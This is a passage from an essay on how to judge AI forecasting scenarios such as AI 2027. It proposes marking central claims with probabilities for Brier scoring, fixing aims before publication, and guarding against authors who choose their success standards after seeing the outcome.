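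Accuracy would be much easier to measure if authors marked perhaps twenty central claims before publication and gave each a probability. Readers could then calculate Brier scores for those claims, and would know that the rest of the story was there to connect them. For claims that depend on others, authors could give a conditional probability, so that one early error doesn't count against everything after it.

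Errors should be counted with care, because a sloppy text contains more of them. A scenario should get credit for an error when the authors corrected it and the correction mattered. To measure new ideas, the authors could write down their main beliefs before they start and have outsiders compare the list with what they believe at the end.

Decisions are the hardest to measure, and a changed decision isn't always a good one. If AGI takes decades, AI 2027 will have harmed any student who gave up a long degree because of it, even if it also started a lively debate. A scenario's usefulness therefore depends partly on its accuracy, at least when people act on its dates. A wrong date matters much less to a reader who only borrows an idea, such as the need for technology to verify a treaty.

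### Falling back on usefulness

If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, the authors could say that the scenario still got people talking. That might be true, but authors who choose the standard after seeing the result can always pick one that their scenario meets.

AI 2027 is only partly open to this charge. At publication it named accuracy as its goal and also expressed the hope of starting a broad conversation. It can fairly take credit for that conversation even if the forecast fails, but the conversation wouldn't excuse the failure, because AI 2027 aimed for both. Reasons given later should count for less. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), recorded well over a year after publication, Lifland added that a scenario helps people who agree with it decide which work to do first. This is plausible, but someone would have to show which work changed.

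A scenario written for another purpose can also be credited as a forecast if it proves accurate. Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay mainly to clarify his thinking, but its accuracy became his best-known credential. If it had been inaccurate, he could reasonably have called it a writing exercise, and few people would have held it against him.

Authors can prevent both problems by writing a page before publication. In it they would list their aims in order of importance, define what would count as failure for each, and name a grading date and a grader from outside the team. Readers could then tell if the authors later changed their minds about what the scenario was for.
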